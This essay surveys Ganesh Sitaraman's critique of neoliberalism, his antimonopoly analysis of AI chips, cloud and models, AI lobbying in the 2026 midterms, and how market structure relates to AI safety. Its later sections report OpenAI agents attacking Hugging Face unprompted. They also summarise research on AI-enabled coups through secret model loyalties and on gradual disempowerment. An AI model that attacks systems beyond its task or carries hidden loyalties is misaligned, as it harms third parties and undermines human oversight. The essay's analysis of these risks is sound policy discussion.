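# Ganesh Sitaraman on neoliberalism, democracy and the control of artificial intelligence

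## Sitaraman's critique of neoliberalism

Ganesh Sitaraman is an American law professor at Vanderbilt University who writes about constitutional law, economic policy and foreign affairs. Much of this work rests on the old idea that a democracy is in danger when a few people or companies hold too much economic power. Since 2019 Sitaraman has applied the idea, usually with co-authors, to the companies that supply artificial intelligence (AI). The broadest statement of the idea has little to do with AI and comes in a critique of the economic policies that the United States and much of the world adopted from about 1980.

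Sitaraman has also worked in politics, mainly for Elizabeth Warren, the Democratic senator from Massachusetts, who once taught Sitaraman at Harvard Law School. According to Vanderbilt University's biography, Sitaraman was policy director of Warren's 2012 Senate campaign, senior counsel in the Senate, and senior advisor to the 2020 presidential campaign. Sitaraman now directs the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a university centre that develops policy proposals and has published several papers on AI. Sitaraman published the critique of neoliberalism, *The Great Democracy*, in December 2019, during Warren's presidential run.

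### From four policies to a backlash

Sitaraman conceded to the interviewer Andy Fitch that "neoliberalism" is a tough word, which some people hear only as an insult. *After Neoliberalism* (2019), which Sitaraman adapted from the book for The Nation magazine, avoids most of that dispute by defining the term through four policies: deregulation (lifting rules on industries), liberalization (opening up trade and capital markets), privatization (moving public services and property into private hands) and austerity (cutting public spending). By that definition, Bill Clinton, who deregulated Wall Street and telecommunications, was as much a neoliberal as Ronald Reagan. The policies also rest on a philosophy. After the Second World War, government, large companies and unions balanced their interests against one another. Neoliberals held individuals responsible for themselves and left the balancing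 to markets.

Sitaraman's argument that this damaged democracy starts with income inequality. The richest 1 percent of Americans took about 8.5 percent of national income in 1976 and more than 20 percent in 2014, according to an excerpt from the book in The New Republic, and the top shares in Britain and Australia at least doubled. A study by The Economist also found that two-thirds of industries became more concentrated between 1997 and 2012. Inequality and concentration rose while the four policies were in force, but these figures can't establish how much of the rise the policies caused.

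Wealth then turns into political influence. Rich people and large companies take part in politics more, spend more on it and lobby more. Sitaraman cites political scientists who find the US government highly responsive to these groups and largely unresponsive to everyone else. This makes the problem hard to reverse. In an interview with Brian Kettenring, *Neoliberalism Is Over. What Comes Next?*, Sitaraman asks why people whose wealth has given them political power would allow reforms that reduce both.

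Sitaraman argues that the same individualism also weakened the ties between citizens. People still need to belong, so as civic associations declined they fell back on religious, ethnic and cultural groups, which demagogues set against each other. This is probably the weakest step in his argument. He supports the economic steps with numbers but, in the New Republic text, gives none for the loss of solidarity, and he grants that race and culture have always mattered in politics.

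Sitaraman argues that governments responded to the 2008 financial crash by adjusting the old system when they should have restructured it. His main example is the Dodd-Frank Act, the American financial reform passed in response. Congress could have passed a plain rule splitting up the banks, as the Glass-Steagall Act had once done. Instead it chose the Volcker Rule, which banned banks from trading for their own profit but had so many exceptions that regulators needed hundreds of pages to explain it. Sitaraman blames a "technocratic ideology", and in particular the "complexity canard", the claim that a field is too complicated for anyone but its specialists to reform. Meanwhile, public disaffection continued, and demagogues could use it.

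### Four possible successors

Sitaraman holds that the neoliberal era has ended and considers four things that might replace it.

Reformed neoliberalism would keep the basic structure but soften the results, for instance through a universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone. Sitaraman rejects it because it does not address the causes of inequality, so the resentment continues. Nationalist populism, which Sitaraman associates with Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, combines ethnic or cultural nationalism with economic policies for ordinary people. Sitaraman questions its feasibility because political and economic elites oppose both parts of the programme, and Trump abandoned it in office after campaigning on it in 2016.

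In 2019, authoritarianism was the future that got the most attention. Sitaraman shares the worry but thinks the word leaves out the economic half of the problem. The popular books on how democracies die covered elections, courts, the press and constitutional norms, with little on who was getting rich. In countries such as Russia and Hungary, Sitaraman argues, a small group grows wealthy through political connections, rigs the political system to stay in power, and keeps the public divided with nationalism. Sitaraman therefore calls this future "nationalist oligarchy", with Trumpism as the American variant. The name affects the remedy, because if such a government rests on corrupt wealth, repairing constitutional norms won't be enough to dislodge it.

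The blog Democracy Paradox reasonably objects that Sitaraman treats right-wing populism as an outgrowth of neoliberalism, when it may be a competitor. Trump's agenda, for example, was quite different from that of a libertarian such as Paul Ryan, the former Republican Speaker of the House. If the blog is right, a government could drop free trade and austerity and still run the country for a few rich allies, so ending neoliberal policy would not by itself remove the danger of oligarchy.

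### Economic, united and political democracy

Sitaraman wants the remaining future, which requires more than fair elections. It requires economic democracy, with wealth and economic power spread widely enough that no small group can dominate politics. It also requires what he calls a united democracy, with enough solidarity that citizens see themselves as sharing a future; one proposal would merge the Peace Corps, AmeriCorps and VISTA into a single national service programme. Finally, it requires political democracy, in which government answers to majorities rather than to donors and lobbyists. Sitaraman thinks each depends on the others. For example, extreme inequality corrupts elections, and a government that ignores the majority will not reduce inequality.

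In economic policy, Sitaraman prefers what the political scientist Jacob Hacker calls predistribution, which means setting market rules so that incomes are more equal to begin with. Redistribution instead taxes back some of the money after the market has produced unequal incomes. The difference matters for power as well as money, because a basic income paid out of a monopoly's profits leaves the monopoly in place.

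Reviewers preferred Sitaraman's critique of neoliberalism to his proposed reforms. Democracy Paradox praised the opening chapters on neoliberalism but objected that he develops no single reform in depth. Richard Flanagan, reviewing *The Great Democracy* for the library journal Choice, was harsher. He called the book "lightly researched" and said the 2020 Democratic candidates already had its list of reforms on their websites.

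The argument for economic democracy is much older than neoliberalism, and Sitaraman had set it out two years before in *The Crisis of the Middle-Class Constitution* (2017). It belongs to the republican tradition (unrelated to the Republican Party), which studies how self-governing states survive. As Sitaraman summarized it for Fitch, philosophers and statesmen since the Greeks and Romans have feared that severe inequality destroys such states. Either the rich oppress the poor and the state becomes an oligarchy, or the poor follow a demagogue to overthrow the rich and the demagogue becomes a tyrant. In both cases the imbalance of power does the harm, even if the rich made their money without cheating and nobody paid too much for anything.

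The long history of worry that great fortunes lead to tyranny isn't evidence of how often they do. The United States did not become a tyranny despite the great fortunes of the late nineteenth century, and Sitaraman credits the generation that saw the danger and passed laws against it.

### Antitrust and utility law

The best known of those laws are the antitrust laws, which forbid companies to fix prices, to merge in ways that stifle competition, or to build or keep monopolies by unfair means. Congress passed the Sherman Act in 1890. In 1914 it added the Clayton Act and created the Federal Trade Commission to help enforce the antitrust laws.

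Utility law developed alongside antitrust, for industries such as railways, electricity and telephones. Sitaraman and three other law professors have written a textbook to revive it as NPU law, short for networks, platforms and utilities. Ricks, Sitaraman and colleagues explain in *Introduction to the Symposium on Networks, Platforms, and Utilities* that antitrust protects the competitive process, while utility law mostly covers industries that competition can't adequately regulate. Utility law also controls a business more closely than antitrust does, since a public body may decide what services a company offers, whom it must serve and what it may charge. Sitaraman counts both bodies of law as parts of a wider antimonopoly policy, along with public options, which are goods or services that government provides alongside private ones, such as public libraries and the postal service.

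Judges narrowed antitrust in the late 1970s. Sitaraman puts most emphasis on Robert Bork's 1978 book *The Antitrust Paradox*, which argued that the law should protect only "consumer welfare", in practice low prices, and otherwise leave efficient companies alone. Regulation (2025), a magazine of the libertarian Cato Institute, describes much the same change approvingly. It says that scholars linked to the University of Chicago exposed inefficient rules that judges had made up, and that the Supreme Court began to accept their approach in 1977. In that year's *Sylvania* case, the Court replaced an automatic prohibition with an inquiry into economic effects, so the change was already under way when Bork's book appeared. Both accounts agree that courts set aside the political and social dangers of a powerful company and considered how it affected consumers.

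Sitaraman told Fitch that the narrow consumer welfare standard helped to justify new monopolies, and cited Facebook as a company that grew by buying potential rivals. Someone who leaves Facebook for Instagram or WhatsApp is still using a Facebook product. None of the three charges its users a fee, so a test based on consumer prices can detect little harm. Joseph Coniglio, who defends the standard, accepts that the neoliberal order may have serious problems but denies that competition policy is one of them. The standard has lasted, and critics of the antitrust revival such as Auer and Radic, in *The Legacy of Neo-Brandeisianism*, see little sign that American courts will abandon it.

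Utility law fared worse. Felix Frankfurter, later a Supreme Court justice, taught the subject at Harvard for nineteen years. By the end of the twentieth century, lawyers had almost stopped treating it as a single field, and Congress and the agencies had dismantled much of the regulation. Sitaraman later wrote a book about one case, the airlines, and told Harvard Law Today that everything miserable about flying follows from "one big public policy choice", the decision to deregulate in 1978.

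Sitaraman's argument relies heavily on the idea that deregulation is a choice. He says markets don't exist in nature. They depend on laws that people wrote, and even a corporation exists only because a state grants it a charter. So when a government deregulates an industry, it chooses one set of rules over another, and voters can ask for a different set. This is a good answer to anyone who calls deregulation inevitable, but it doesn't show that deregulation was the wrong choice.

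### Who deregulated, and why

Sitaraman starts his account of neoliberalism with the Thatcher and Reagan revolutions, whose ideas then spread to the centre and later the left. The historians Elizabeth Popp Berman and Paul Sabin, whose books Phenomenal World's *Politics and Expertise* (2022) reviews together, trace much of the impulse for these ideas to American liberals in earlier years. Liberal economists were already pressing for transport deregulation in the 1960s. Ralph Nader's consumer movement gave the cause popular appeal, Senator Ted Kennedy took it up and President Jimmy Carter made it a priority. By the time Reagan took office, Washington had fully or almost fully deregulated airlines, trucking, cargo shipping and railways.

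The consumer advocates' reasons for supporting deregulation are awkward for Sitaraman, because they shared his suspicion of concentrated private power and thought they were acting on it. They believed that regulators had grown too close to the companies they oversaw and that the two together were keeping prices up. Airlines that couldn't compete on price competed on luxury, which raised costs. Elizabeth Bailey, in *Air Transportation Deregulation*, recalls that academics could show that fares were half as high in states with little regulation. Prices fell after deregulation.

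The best reply, from the same review, is that lower prices were only part of the outcome. Companies also withdrew from rural areas, pay and conditions got worse, and control of the industries became more concentrated over time. The liberal economists were also less independent of the neoliberals than they look, since both had trained in a discipline that was already pushing aside colleagues who studied corporate power by the 1950s. Sitaraman can also accept most of the history without weakening his argument much, because the changes were still a choice even if liberals made it. He told Kettenring that the Democrats of the era were neoliberals too.

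That reply doesn't settle the consumer advocates' complaint that regulators come to serve the industries they regulate, which economists call capture. In *NPU and the Long Interregnum*, William Boyd welcomes the revival of utility law but acknowledges that it risks bringing back capture, overinvestment and weak innovation. He adds that the early architects of utility regulation raised these concerns well before the neoliberals did.

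### The links to AI

In 2019 Sitaraman's interest in technology was mostly in platforms. He described to Fitch a plan to break up certain conglomerates by function, so that a company running an online marketplace, as Amazon does, could not also own businesses that sell on it. He presents this rule, known as structural separation, as a traditional tool that needs little change for new technology. AI does not come up in the chapter titles of *The Great Democracy*, in the excerpts that The Nation and The New Republic published, or in the interviews with Fitch and Kettenring.

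On 10 November 2019, the month before the book came out, the New York Times published *Artificial Intelligence Is Too Important to Leave to Google and Facebook Alone*, by Ben Gansky, Michael Martin and Sitaraman. Gansky and Martin worked at Free Machine, a non-profit organisation concerned with technology and civic participation. The three argued that AI depends on large stores of data, and that the biggest technology companies gather this data by watching their users, which gives them a growing lead over smaller firms. These companies had also bought competitors and hired many of the best engineers. The article proposed a pool of government data open to vetted users, with privacy protections. It also called for more public money for research and for government use of AI in fields such as health, transport and energy as well as defence. These measures would give public bodies and start-ups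 a way to compete with the large companies, which could still collect data.

Sitaraman's later work on AI draws on this critique mainly in footnotes. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) cites his 2017 book for the point that concentrated economic power endangers republics. *The Global Rise of Public AI* (Sitaraman and Parek, 2025) cites *The Great Democracy* for its definition of neoliberalism, but replaces "liberalization" with "globalization", and describes government investment in AI infrastructure as a step away from neoliberalism. Sitaraman co-wrote all three of these AI texts, and his co-authors may not accept the rest of the critique.

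## How control of the AI industry could become political power

In 2019, Sitaraman's concern about AI was mostly with data. By 2024, when he and Tejas Narechania, a law professor at Berkeley, wrote *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, his concern had grown to cover everything an AI product depends on. Narechania and Sitaraman call this supply chain the AI stack and divide it into four layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. They argue that a few companies control the lower layers and can use one layer to take over the next, and that the resulting wealth and reach endanger democracy.

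### Who controls each layer

Concentration is most extreme in chips. Training an AI model takes an enormous number of parallel calculations, which graphics processors (GPUs) do well. Nvidia, which designs GPUs, had between 80 and 95 percent of the AI chip market in 2023, depending on the estimate. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Corporation (TSMC) manufactures Nvidia's designs and had 58.5 percent of the contract chipmaking market in 2022. Samsung had 15.8 percent and was the only other company making the smallest chips. Those chips also require photolithography machines, which print the circuits. Only the Dutch company ASML sells them, for up to $200 million each.

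The cloud layer is computing power for rent. Amazon had over 30 percent of this market, Microsoft close to 20 percent, and Google came third. Few newcomers can afford to build data centres on that scale, and customers rarely switch providers. Switching means reworking their software, hiring people who know the new system, and often paying "egress fees" to get their data out. Some businesses said that even a 20 percent discount wouldn't make them switch.

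Anyone can build an application, but models are harder to classify. In 2024 Narechania and Sitaraman expected that many fields would end up with one or a few foundation models, the large general models on which developers build applications. Training is expensive, and developers can use data from a popular model's users to improve it, which attracts more users.

The market shares above date from 2021 to 2023. In *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence*, which he wrote alone in 2025, Sitaraman named the same leaders in chips and cloud but called the model layer "more competitive". OpenAI, Meta, Google and Anthropic were all near the front, and foreign firms such as France's Mistral were also in the market. Sitaraman added that even the newer companies were "well-resourced juggernauts", which is fair, but four or five rivals is still more than the earlier article suggested. The claim of an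 AI oligopoly now rests mainly on chips and cloud.

### Owning more than one layer

Suppose a start-up builds a legal research tool that uses OpenAI's model through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. OpenAI sets the price and the terms. If OpenAI then launches its own legal tool, it can charge the start-up more than it charges itself, keep the newest model for its own product for a few months, or cut the start-up off. The start-up may also rent its computing power from Microsoft, a large investor in OpenAI.

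Companies in the AI stack have already done similar things. During a chip shortage, TSMC put Apple's orders ahead of other customers' orders. Microsoft threatened to cut off rival search engines that licensed its search data if they used the data to train their own AI. In 2019 Amazon released a database service based on MongoDB, an open-source product, and competed with its developers. Investors who expect such treatment may decline to fund a start-up, and economists have modelled the resulting "kill zone" around dominant platforms.

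Narechania and Sitaraman admit, though, that integration isn't always bad. Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft all design AI chips, partly to stop depending on Nvidia. This makes the chip market less of a monopoly but the AI stack more integrated. They think competition is most robust when there are several chip suppliers that own nothing further up the stack. But a chip designed for one company's models may do the work faster and more cheaply, and they leave open which arrangement is better.

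### Four kinds of harm

The economic harms are high prices, poor quality and less innovation, as with other monopolies. The security harms come from a single point of failure. A war over Taiwan could stop the supply of advanced chips, and an attack on one cloud provider, or a careless employee there, could take down dozens of AI services at once. Concentration also widens inequality, because the profits go to the executives, engineers and shareholders of a few companies, most of them in a few rich countries.

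The remaining harm is to democracy. It takes up about two of the article's seventy-odd pages, surprisingly little given that it connects the AI work to Sitaraman's older argument that a republic can't survive great imbalances of economic power. Narechania and Sitaraman describe two ways this harm could occur.

### Influence over what people read

If most sources of information run on a few models, the owners of those models gain a great deal of influence over which subjects people hear about and how those subjects are presented. A company might use that influence to favour whatever earns it money, while an individual owner might use it to promote an ideology or an odd preoccupation.

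The article has no example of an owner doing this for political ends. Its closest example is a hypothetical about shopping, in which someone asks Microsoft's search engine what to do at the weekend and it suggests *Call of Duty*, a video game Microsoft owns. A search engine could presumably favor its owner's interests in the same way when someone asks about a tax bill.

This danger is plausible, but so far it is a prediction. Its likelihood depends on how many models people use, and Sitaraman now describes the model layer as more competitive. A reader who distrusts one chatbot can ask another. But people may use fewer models than the number on offer suggests, because Google and Microsoft build AI into products that people already have open all day, and many users will never choose a model.

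### Influence over what governments do

Wealth can also buy political influence, as *The Great Democracy* describes, and this route to power doesn't depend on AI in particular. Narechania and Sitaraman add that powerful companies lobby on subjects outside their own industry. They say that when the wealthy and the majority disagree, the wealthy usually prevail, and that majority preferences then have "essentially no effect on policy outcomes". They base this on several works of political science, the best known of which is Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page's *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014).

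Gilens and Page collected 1,779 survey questions, asked between 1981 and 2002, about whether Americans favoured particular changes in national policy. For each question, they estimated support among people with middle incomes and people at the 90th percentile. They recorded which side the major interest groups took and whether the government made the change within four years. On its own, middle-income opinion predicts policy fairly well. But when Gilens and Page put all three influences into one statistical model, the effect of middle-income opinion fell almost to zero, while the affluent and the interest groups kept large effects. A change had about an 18 percent chance of adoption when one in five affluent people supported it, and about a 45 percent chance when four in five did.

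J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien reanalyzed the same data in *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017) and found that majorities of the rich and of the middle class agreed on about 90 percent of the questions. On the 185 where they disagreed, the rich got their way 53 percent of the time and the middle class 47 percent.

Both results can be true. If the middle class and the rich nearly always agree, the middle class will usually get what it wants, even if politicians listen only to the rich. Gilens and Page made this point, and people who win only because richer people happen to agree with them have little security. Counting majorities also treats a narrow disagreement the same as a wide one. Even so, 53 to 47 is hard to reconcile with the claim that the wealthy usually prevail, and the article should have stated that claim more cautiously.

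The data also fit the AI case rather loosely. An American at the 90th percentile earned about $146,000 a year in 2012 dollars, an income more typical of a successful dentist than of a technology company's founder, and neither study can measure how much a billionaire's opinion influences policy. Gilens and Page provide more useful evidence on interest groups, finding that organised groups, and business groups most of all, influenced policy independently of public opinion. The count by Branham and colleagues compares income groups, so it does not challenge that finding. The article's case is therefore stronger for companies that lobby than for rich individuals.

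AI companies have begun to lobby more. Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun* gives figures for what appears to be the third quarter of 2025. Meta spent $5.8 million, and Nvidia spent $1.9 million, up from $80,000 in the same quarter a year earlier. Anthropic and OpenAI each spent about $1 million, a record for both. These sums are small for companies of this size, and they don't include some kinds of access. The same newsletter noted that President Trump cited a call with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as part of the reason for not sending the National Guard to San Francisco.

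The industry has also lost in Congress. In mid-2025 Congress came close to passing a moratorium on state AI laws, which many AI companies wanted, but the proposal died when Senator Marsha Blackburn backed out of the deal. Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* recounts that less than a day earlier, its writer had complained that AI safety advocates kept "losing every single major policy fight".

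### The 2026 midterms

The November 2026 congressional elections were the first in which AI money played a large part. AI developers, executives and investors had given more than $180 million to political groups by late September, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). Much of it went to super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates.

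The two main networks disagreed about regulation. Leading the Future, whose largest donors were the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wanted light regulation and a national law that would override state laws. Public First wanted stronger safeguards. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, donated to it, and Anthropic itself gave millions to a related non-profit. Sledge (2026) notes in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the company gave the money on the condition that none of it go to elections.

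Leading the Future did badly in the general election. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, reports that it entered only one competitive race, for the Senate in South Carolina, and lost. Its groups had spent $4.8 million there backing the Republican, Darline Graham, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. The Democrat who won had called Graham "Data Center Darline". On the same day, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres, 40 of them against the industry.

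Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, counts $27.9 million in spending from the pro-industry super PACs and $44.4 million from those that favoured safety rules or opposed the industry on populist grounds. The second group did well, but it had spent more, and some of its money also came from people who run AI companies. Its success is therefore weak evidence that money can't buy elections or that Sitaraman's fear is exaggerated.

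In the most expensive contest, however, the candidate with more money behind him lost. Public First spent about $15 million supporting Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's AI safety law, in a Democratic primary in New York City, while Leading the Future spent $8.1 million against him. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future defeated Bores without doing much to counter the policy he supported.

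Most of the Republicans whom either network supported lost in the Democratic landslide, and many would probably have lost without that support too. Observers disagree on how much voters cared about AI. Hashim thinks it decided few votes outside some local races and the ballot measures. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the Democratic wins partly to anxiety about AI and technology. In an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor. The poll doesn't settle the question, because people often tell pollsters that an issue matters to them and then vote for their usual party.

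The election shows that a few very rich donors can't reliably choose the winners once an industry is unpopular, and the donors seem to have noticed. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working, and that Brockman told staff there were no plans for a second $25 million gift.

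Winning seats was only part of the AI groups' purpose. They had copied Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which claimed credit when Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio lost in 2024. White (2026) explains in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that such groups spread money over safe seats to reward friends and improve their win rate, and that much of their hold on Congress comes from lawmakers' fear of being targeted next. They can therefore change how members of Congress vote without unseating them. That threat is now less frightening, because Brown won a Senate seat in 2026 even though the crypto industry spent $64 million to stop him.

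Hashim expects a strong AI safety law to pass in early 2027 as a result. Congress's actions will test Sitaraman's argument better than the election did, because Gilens and Page measured policy outcomes rather than election results. Even then, a safety law would be a victory on an issue the public was watching, and lobbyists succeed more easily when nobody else is paying attention. Hardly anyone votes based on egress fees or the terms of access to a model, which matter more to an antimonopoly lawyer.

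### Open models and new entrants

All of this assumes the oligopoly will last. Defenders of the market think competition is already breaking it up, and they have had good evidence since January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that matched or beat the leading American models with a fraction of the resources. Vice President JD Vance argued soon afterwards that excessive regulation keeps out new competitors.

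DeepSeek's model was also open, so anyone could download and run it without the company's permission. Mistral and several Chinese firms besides DeepSeek offer open models too. If a leading company raises its prices, a customer who can get similar performance from an open model can switch. Adapting an open model to a special purpose costs very little compared with training one, so the start-up with the legal research tool could stop depending on OpenAI.

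Narechania and Sitaraman answered an earlier version of this argument in 2024. They pointed out that "open" covers a range of terms. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1, for example, required Meta's approval for any application with more than 700 million users. They also argued that large companies can use openness to protect their position. Google did this with its Android phone system, which is open source but still forms a duopoly with Apple's. Above all, an open model needs chips and usually, to serve many users, another company's cloud service. Companies that control the chips and cloud services can favour their own models, so Narechania and Sitaraman thought open models might "quickly fall behind".

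That last prediction has not held up well. DeepSeek caught up within months of the article's publication, and open models were still a serious alternative at the end of 2026. The article's historical examples are also selective. It says that Linux, the open-source operating system, never challenged Windows or Apple's iOS at scale, but Linux runs most of the world's servers, and Android is built on it.

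The point about chips and cloud has lasted better. A model that is cheaper to run needs fewer chips for each answer, but a company with millions of users still needs many, and Nvidia and TSMC still dominated the market when Sitaraman described it in 2025. Cloud providers can even gain from free models. Amazon, the largest cloud provider, earns money when people rent its computers to run a model they have downloaded. Open models do help customers a little, because a company can move a downloaded model to another cloud provider, which it can't do with one available only through its owner's API.

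Open models do more to address the worry about control of information than the worry about wealth becoming political power. Nobody can easily control what people read if thousands of developers can copy and change a model. But the profits from chips and cloud computing still go to a few companies, which can spend them on politics whichever model their customers prefer.

The midterms may have strengthened those companies' position. Hashim reports that Goldman Sachs warned investors that temporary bans on data centres could affect about 45 percent of the planned growth in American capacity. The bans would hurt Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which want to expand, but could hurt a new cloud company more because it has no data centres yet.

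## Market structure and the safety of AI models

Most public argument about AI concerns what the models might do, whoever owns them. People who work on model-level safety try to control how a model behaves and what people can use it for. They worry, for example, that a model will help someone build a weapon, or that its developer will lose control of it. Breaking up a company doesn't obviously help with either problem, so a reader might think Sitaraman's interest in ownership means he considers safety less important.

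In his two main texts on AI markets, Sitaraman argues for more attention to market structure, a neglected subject, but doesn't rank concerns about power above safety. Narechania and Sitaraman call the regulation of market structure "an essential complement" to rules on conduct, and they say they aren't offering a comprehensive approach to AI governance. In the 2025 post, Sitaraman writes that the debate in Europe and the United States has "largely been about safety" and that market structure will also shape the future of AI. Neither text gives a rule for choosing when concerns about power and safety conflict.

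### What competition can do for safety

Narechania and Sitaraman use the term "conduct harm" for harm from what an AI application does, such as producing biased output or misinformation. They think a regulator who understands the AI stack will know better where to intervene. If poor training data causes the harm, regulating the companies that process data may do more than regulating each application. If criminals are misusing AI, the government could make cloud or model providers liable for what their customers do, which would push them to screen those customers. It could also require a licence for everyone who uses cloud services or models.

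They admit in a footnote that such duties might raise barriers to entry. Amazon can afford a department that screens customers, but a new cloud company may not. The advice also works best when the stack is concentrated. Checking on three cloud companies is much easier than checking on three hundred, so a policy that multiplied them would make this kind of regulation less practical.

Narechania and Sitaraman also argue that competition gives users alternatives. Suppose a company sells software that diagnoses cancer, and nobody else has the data to build anything as good. The company can raise its price and spend less on accuracy, because a hospital unhappy about missed cancers has no comparable product to switch to. Narechania and Sitaraman conclude that such a market needs either competition or regulation. Rivals with comparable data could win over hospitals by missing fewer cancers. Without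 such rivals, a regulator could set standards for price and quality.

This example works because the hospital wants accurate diagnoses and can measure them. The benefit of competition is less clear in their example of facial recognition. A company that owns several layers of the stack shuts out its competitors, which leaves the police who use its biased software with few alternatives. But the people whom the software misidentifies aren't the customers. Giving the police more choice helps those people only if the police want less biased software, and some forces might prefer the cheapest. Narechania and Sitaraman rightly deny that competition or regulation is sure to fix bias.

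In the dangers that safety researchers fear most, the victims have even less connection to the customer. If a model helps a stranger make a biological weapon, the people who die never had a contract with the model's developer. Ordinary customers lose almost nothing by choosing a model with weak safeguards, and may prefer one if models with stronger safeguards keep refusing harmless requests. Competition improves what buyers notice and care about, so there is good reason to expect it to improve cancer software, but little reason to expect it to make catastrophes less likely.

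### Why more competitors could mean more danger

In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to. The damage was small, but Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a more capable group that behaved as badly could have caused a catastrophe. He adds that other companies, including Anthropic, have had similar but less severe incidents. Different ownership would probably not have made OpenAI's agents safer, because a start-up or a government laboratory running the same system would have faced the same problem.

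A company could slow down to fix such problems, but it would fear that its rivals would not do the same. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that AI developers increasingly agree that they may need to slow down and that none can risk doing so alone. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition asking Washington to back an international framework that could slow development.

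Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman expressed this worry mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each chooses how much care to take, from 0 to 1. Care slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its care, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's care is the probability that its AI is safe. If the AI is unsafe, everyone suffers a disaster. Each team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e measures how much the teams dislike losing to each other.

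Suppose all the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by a margin d. If the leader takes care s, the second team can win only by cutting its own care to just below s − d. Winning that way is worth about s − d, while losing is worth s(1 − e). The second team will therefore cut corners whenever s is greater than d/e, so d/e is the most care the leader can take without giving it a reason to. With a lead of 0.3 and e at its maximum of 1, the leader's care is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70 percent. If e is 0.5, the leader's care can rise to 0.6, and the chance of disaster falls to 40 percent.

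Adding teams tends to shrink the lead. If each team's capability is drawn uniformly at random from some range, the average gap between first and second is a third of that range with two teams and a sixth with five. However, extra teams can make the race safer when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than care. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that danger rises as teams learn more about one another's capabilities, which is a reason to be careful about what rival companies tell each other, even in talks about safety.

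The model differs greatly from the actual industry. It assumes a single race with one winner, whereas AI companies keep releasing new systems and several have stayed near the front. It also concerns the number of companies building the most advanced systems, while Sitaraman's strongest evidence of concentration is about chips and cloud computing. The two are still connected, because cheaper and fairer access to computing power would let more companies build such systems.

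The other reason to prefer few developers is that they are easier to supervise. Amodei wants every leading company to give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. That is manageable with five companies but much harder with fifty. Supervising open models may be close to impossible, because nobody can recall a dangerous model once thousands of people have downloaded it. Criminals can also use open models to get around OpenAI's safeguards, just as start-ups can use them to avoid its prices.

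Europe's top antitrust enforcer thinks competition makes AI safer, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. Amodei gives a partial reason for this view in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). When people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then become more interested in the practice. So rivals can compete on safety when employees or customers can see it and care about it. He accepts that commercial competition also works against safety, and by September 2026 he no longer thought that setting a good example was enough.

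### Concentrated power as a safety problem

In an August 2026 post quoted by Fortune (2026), the technology investor David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, wrote that Amodei considers the most advanced AI too powerful to spread widely, while Sacks and his allies consider it "too powerful to centralize". Many safety researchers would accept both views, and some now study concentrated power as a danger in itself.

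In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider how a small group could use AI to seize control of a country. People who plan coups have always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who can refuse, but sufficiently capable AI could replace them. The head of an AI company might also build a secret loyalty into models that the army later adopts, or keep the most powerful systems for a few insiders. The paper recommends auditing models for secret loyalties and giving several independent parties access to advanced capabilities.

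This is a much more direct route to power than the lobbying and campaign money that Narechania and Sitaraman describe, and it weakens the case for only a few developers. A single closely supervised project would be easy to inspect, but it would also be the most useful project to capture, and its supervisors might be planning the coup themselves.

Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe a slower danger in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Governments and companies serve ordinary people partly because they need those people's work, taxes and spending. As AI takes over more of the work, that need shrinks, and people lose influence even if nobody stages a coup and every model follows its instructions. Competition drives the process, because a company that keeps employing people when AI is cheaper will fall behind.

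Breaking up an AI oligopoly wouldn't stop this, and might speed it up. Sitaraman's broader goal of economic democracy fits the problem better than competition policy. People who own a good share of a country's wealth keep some power even when nobody needs their labour, at least while the law protects what they own.

### The dispute over an antitrust exemption

In September 2026 the two concerns came into direct conflict. In his essay, Amodei proposed outside evaluators and also asked AI companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress. Such agreements are legally risky in the United States because section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Amodei therefore asked the US government for a waiver. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, describes the waiver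 as narrow. It would let competitors discuss safety without breaking the law, and the government would only have to permit the talks. Sam Altman and Elon Musk both supported a slowdown.

The antitrust risk depends on what the companies agree to do. Lawfare discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops work on it and notifies the others, who pause work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little antitrust risk. However, companies racing each other are most likely to abandon this kind of voluntary pause.

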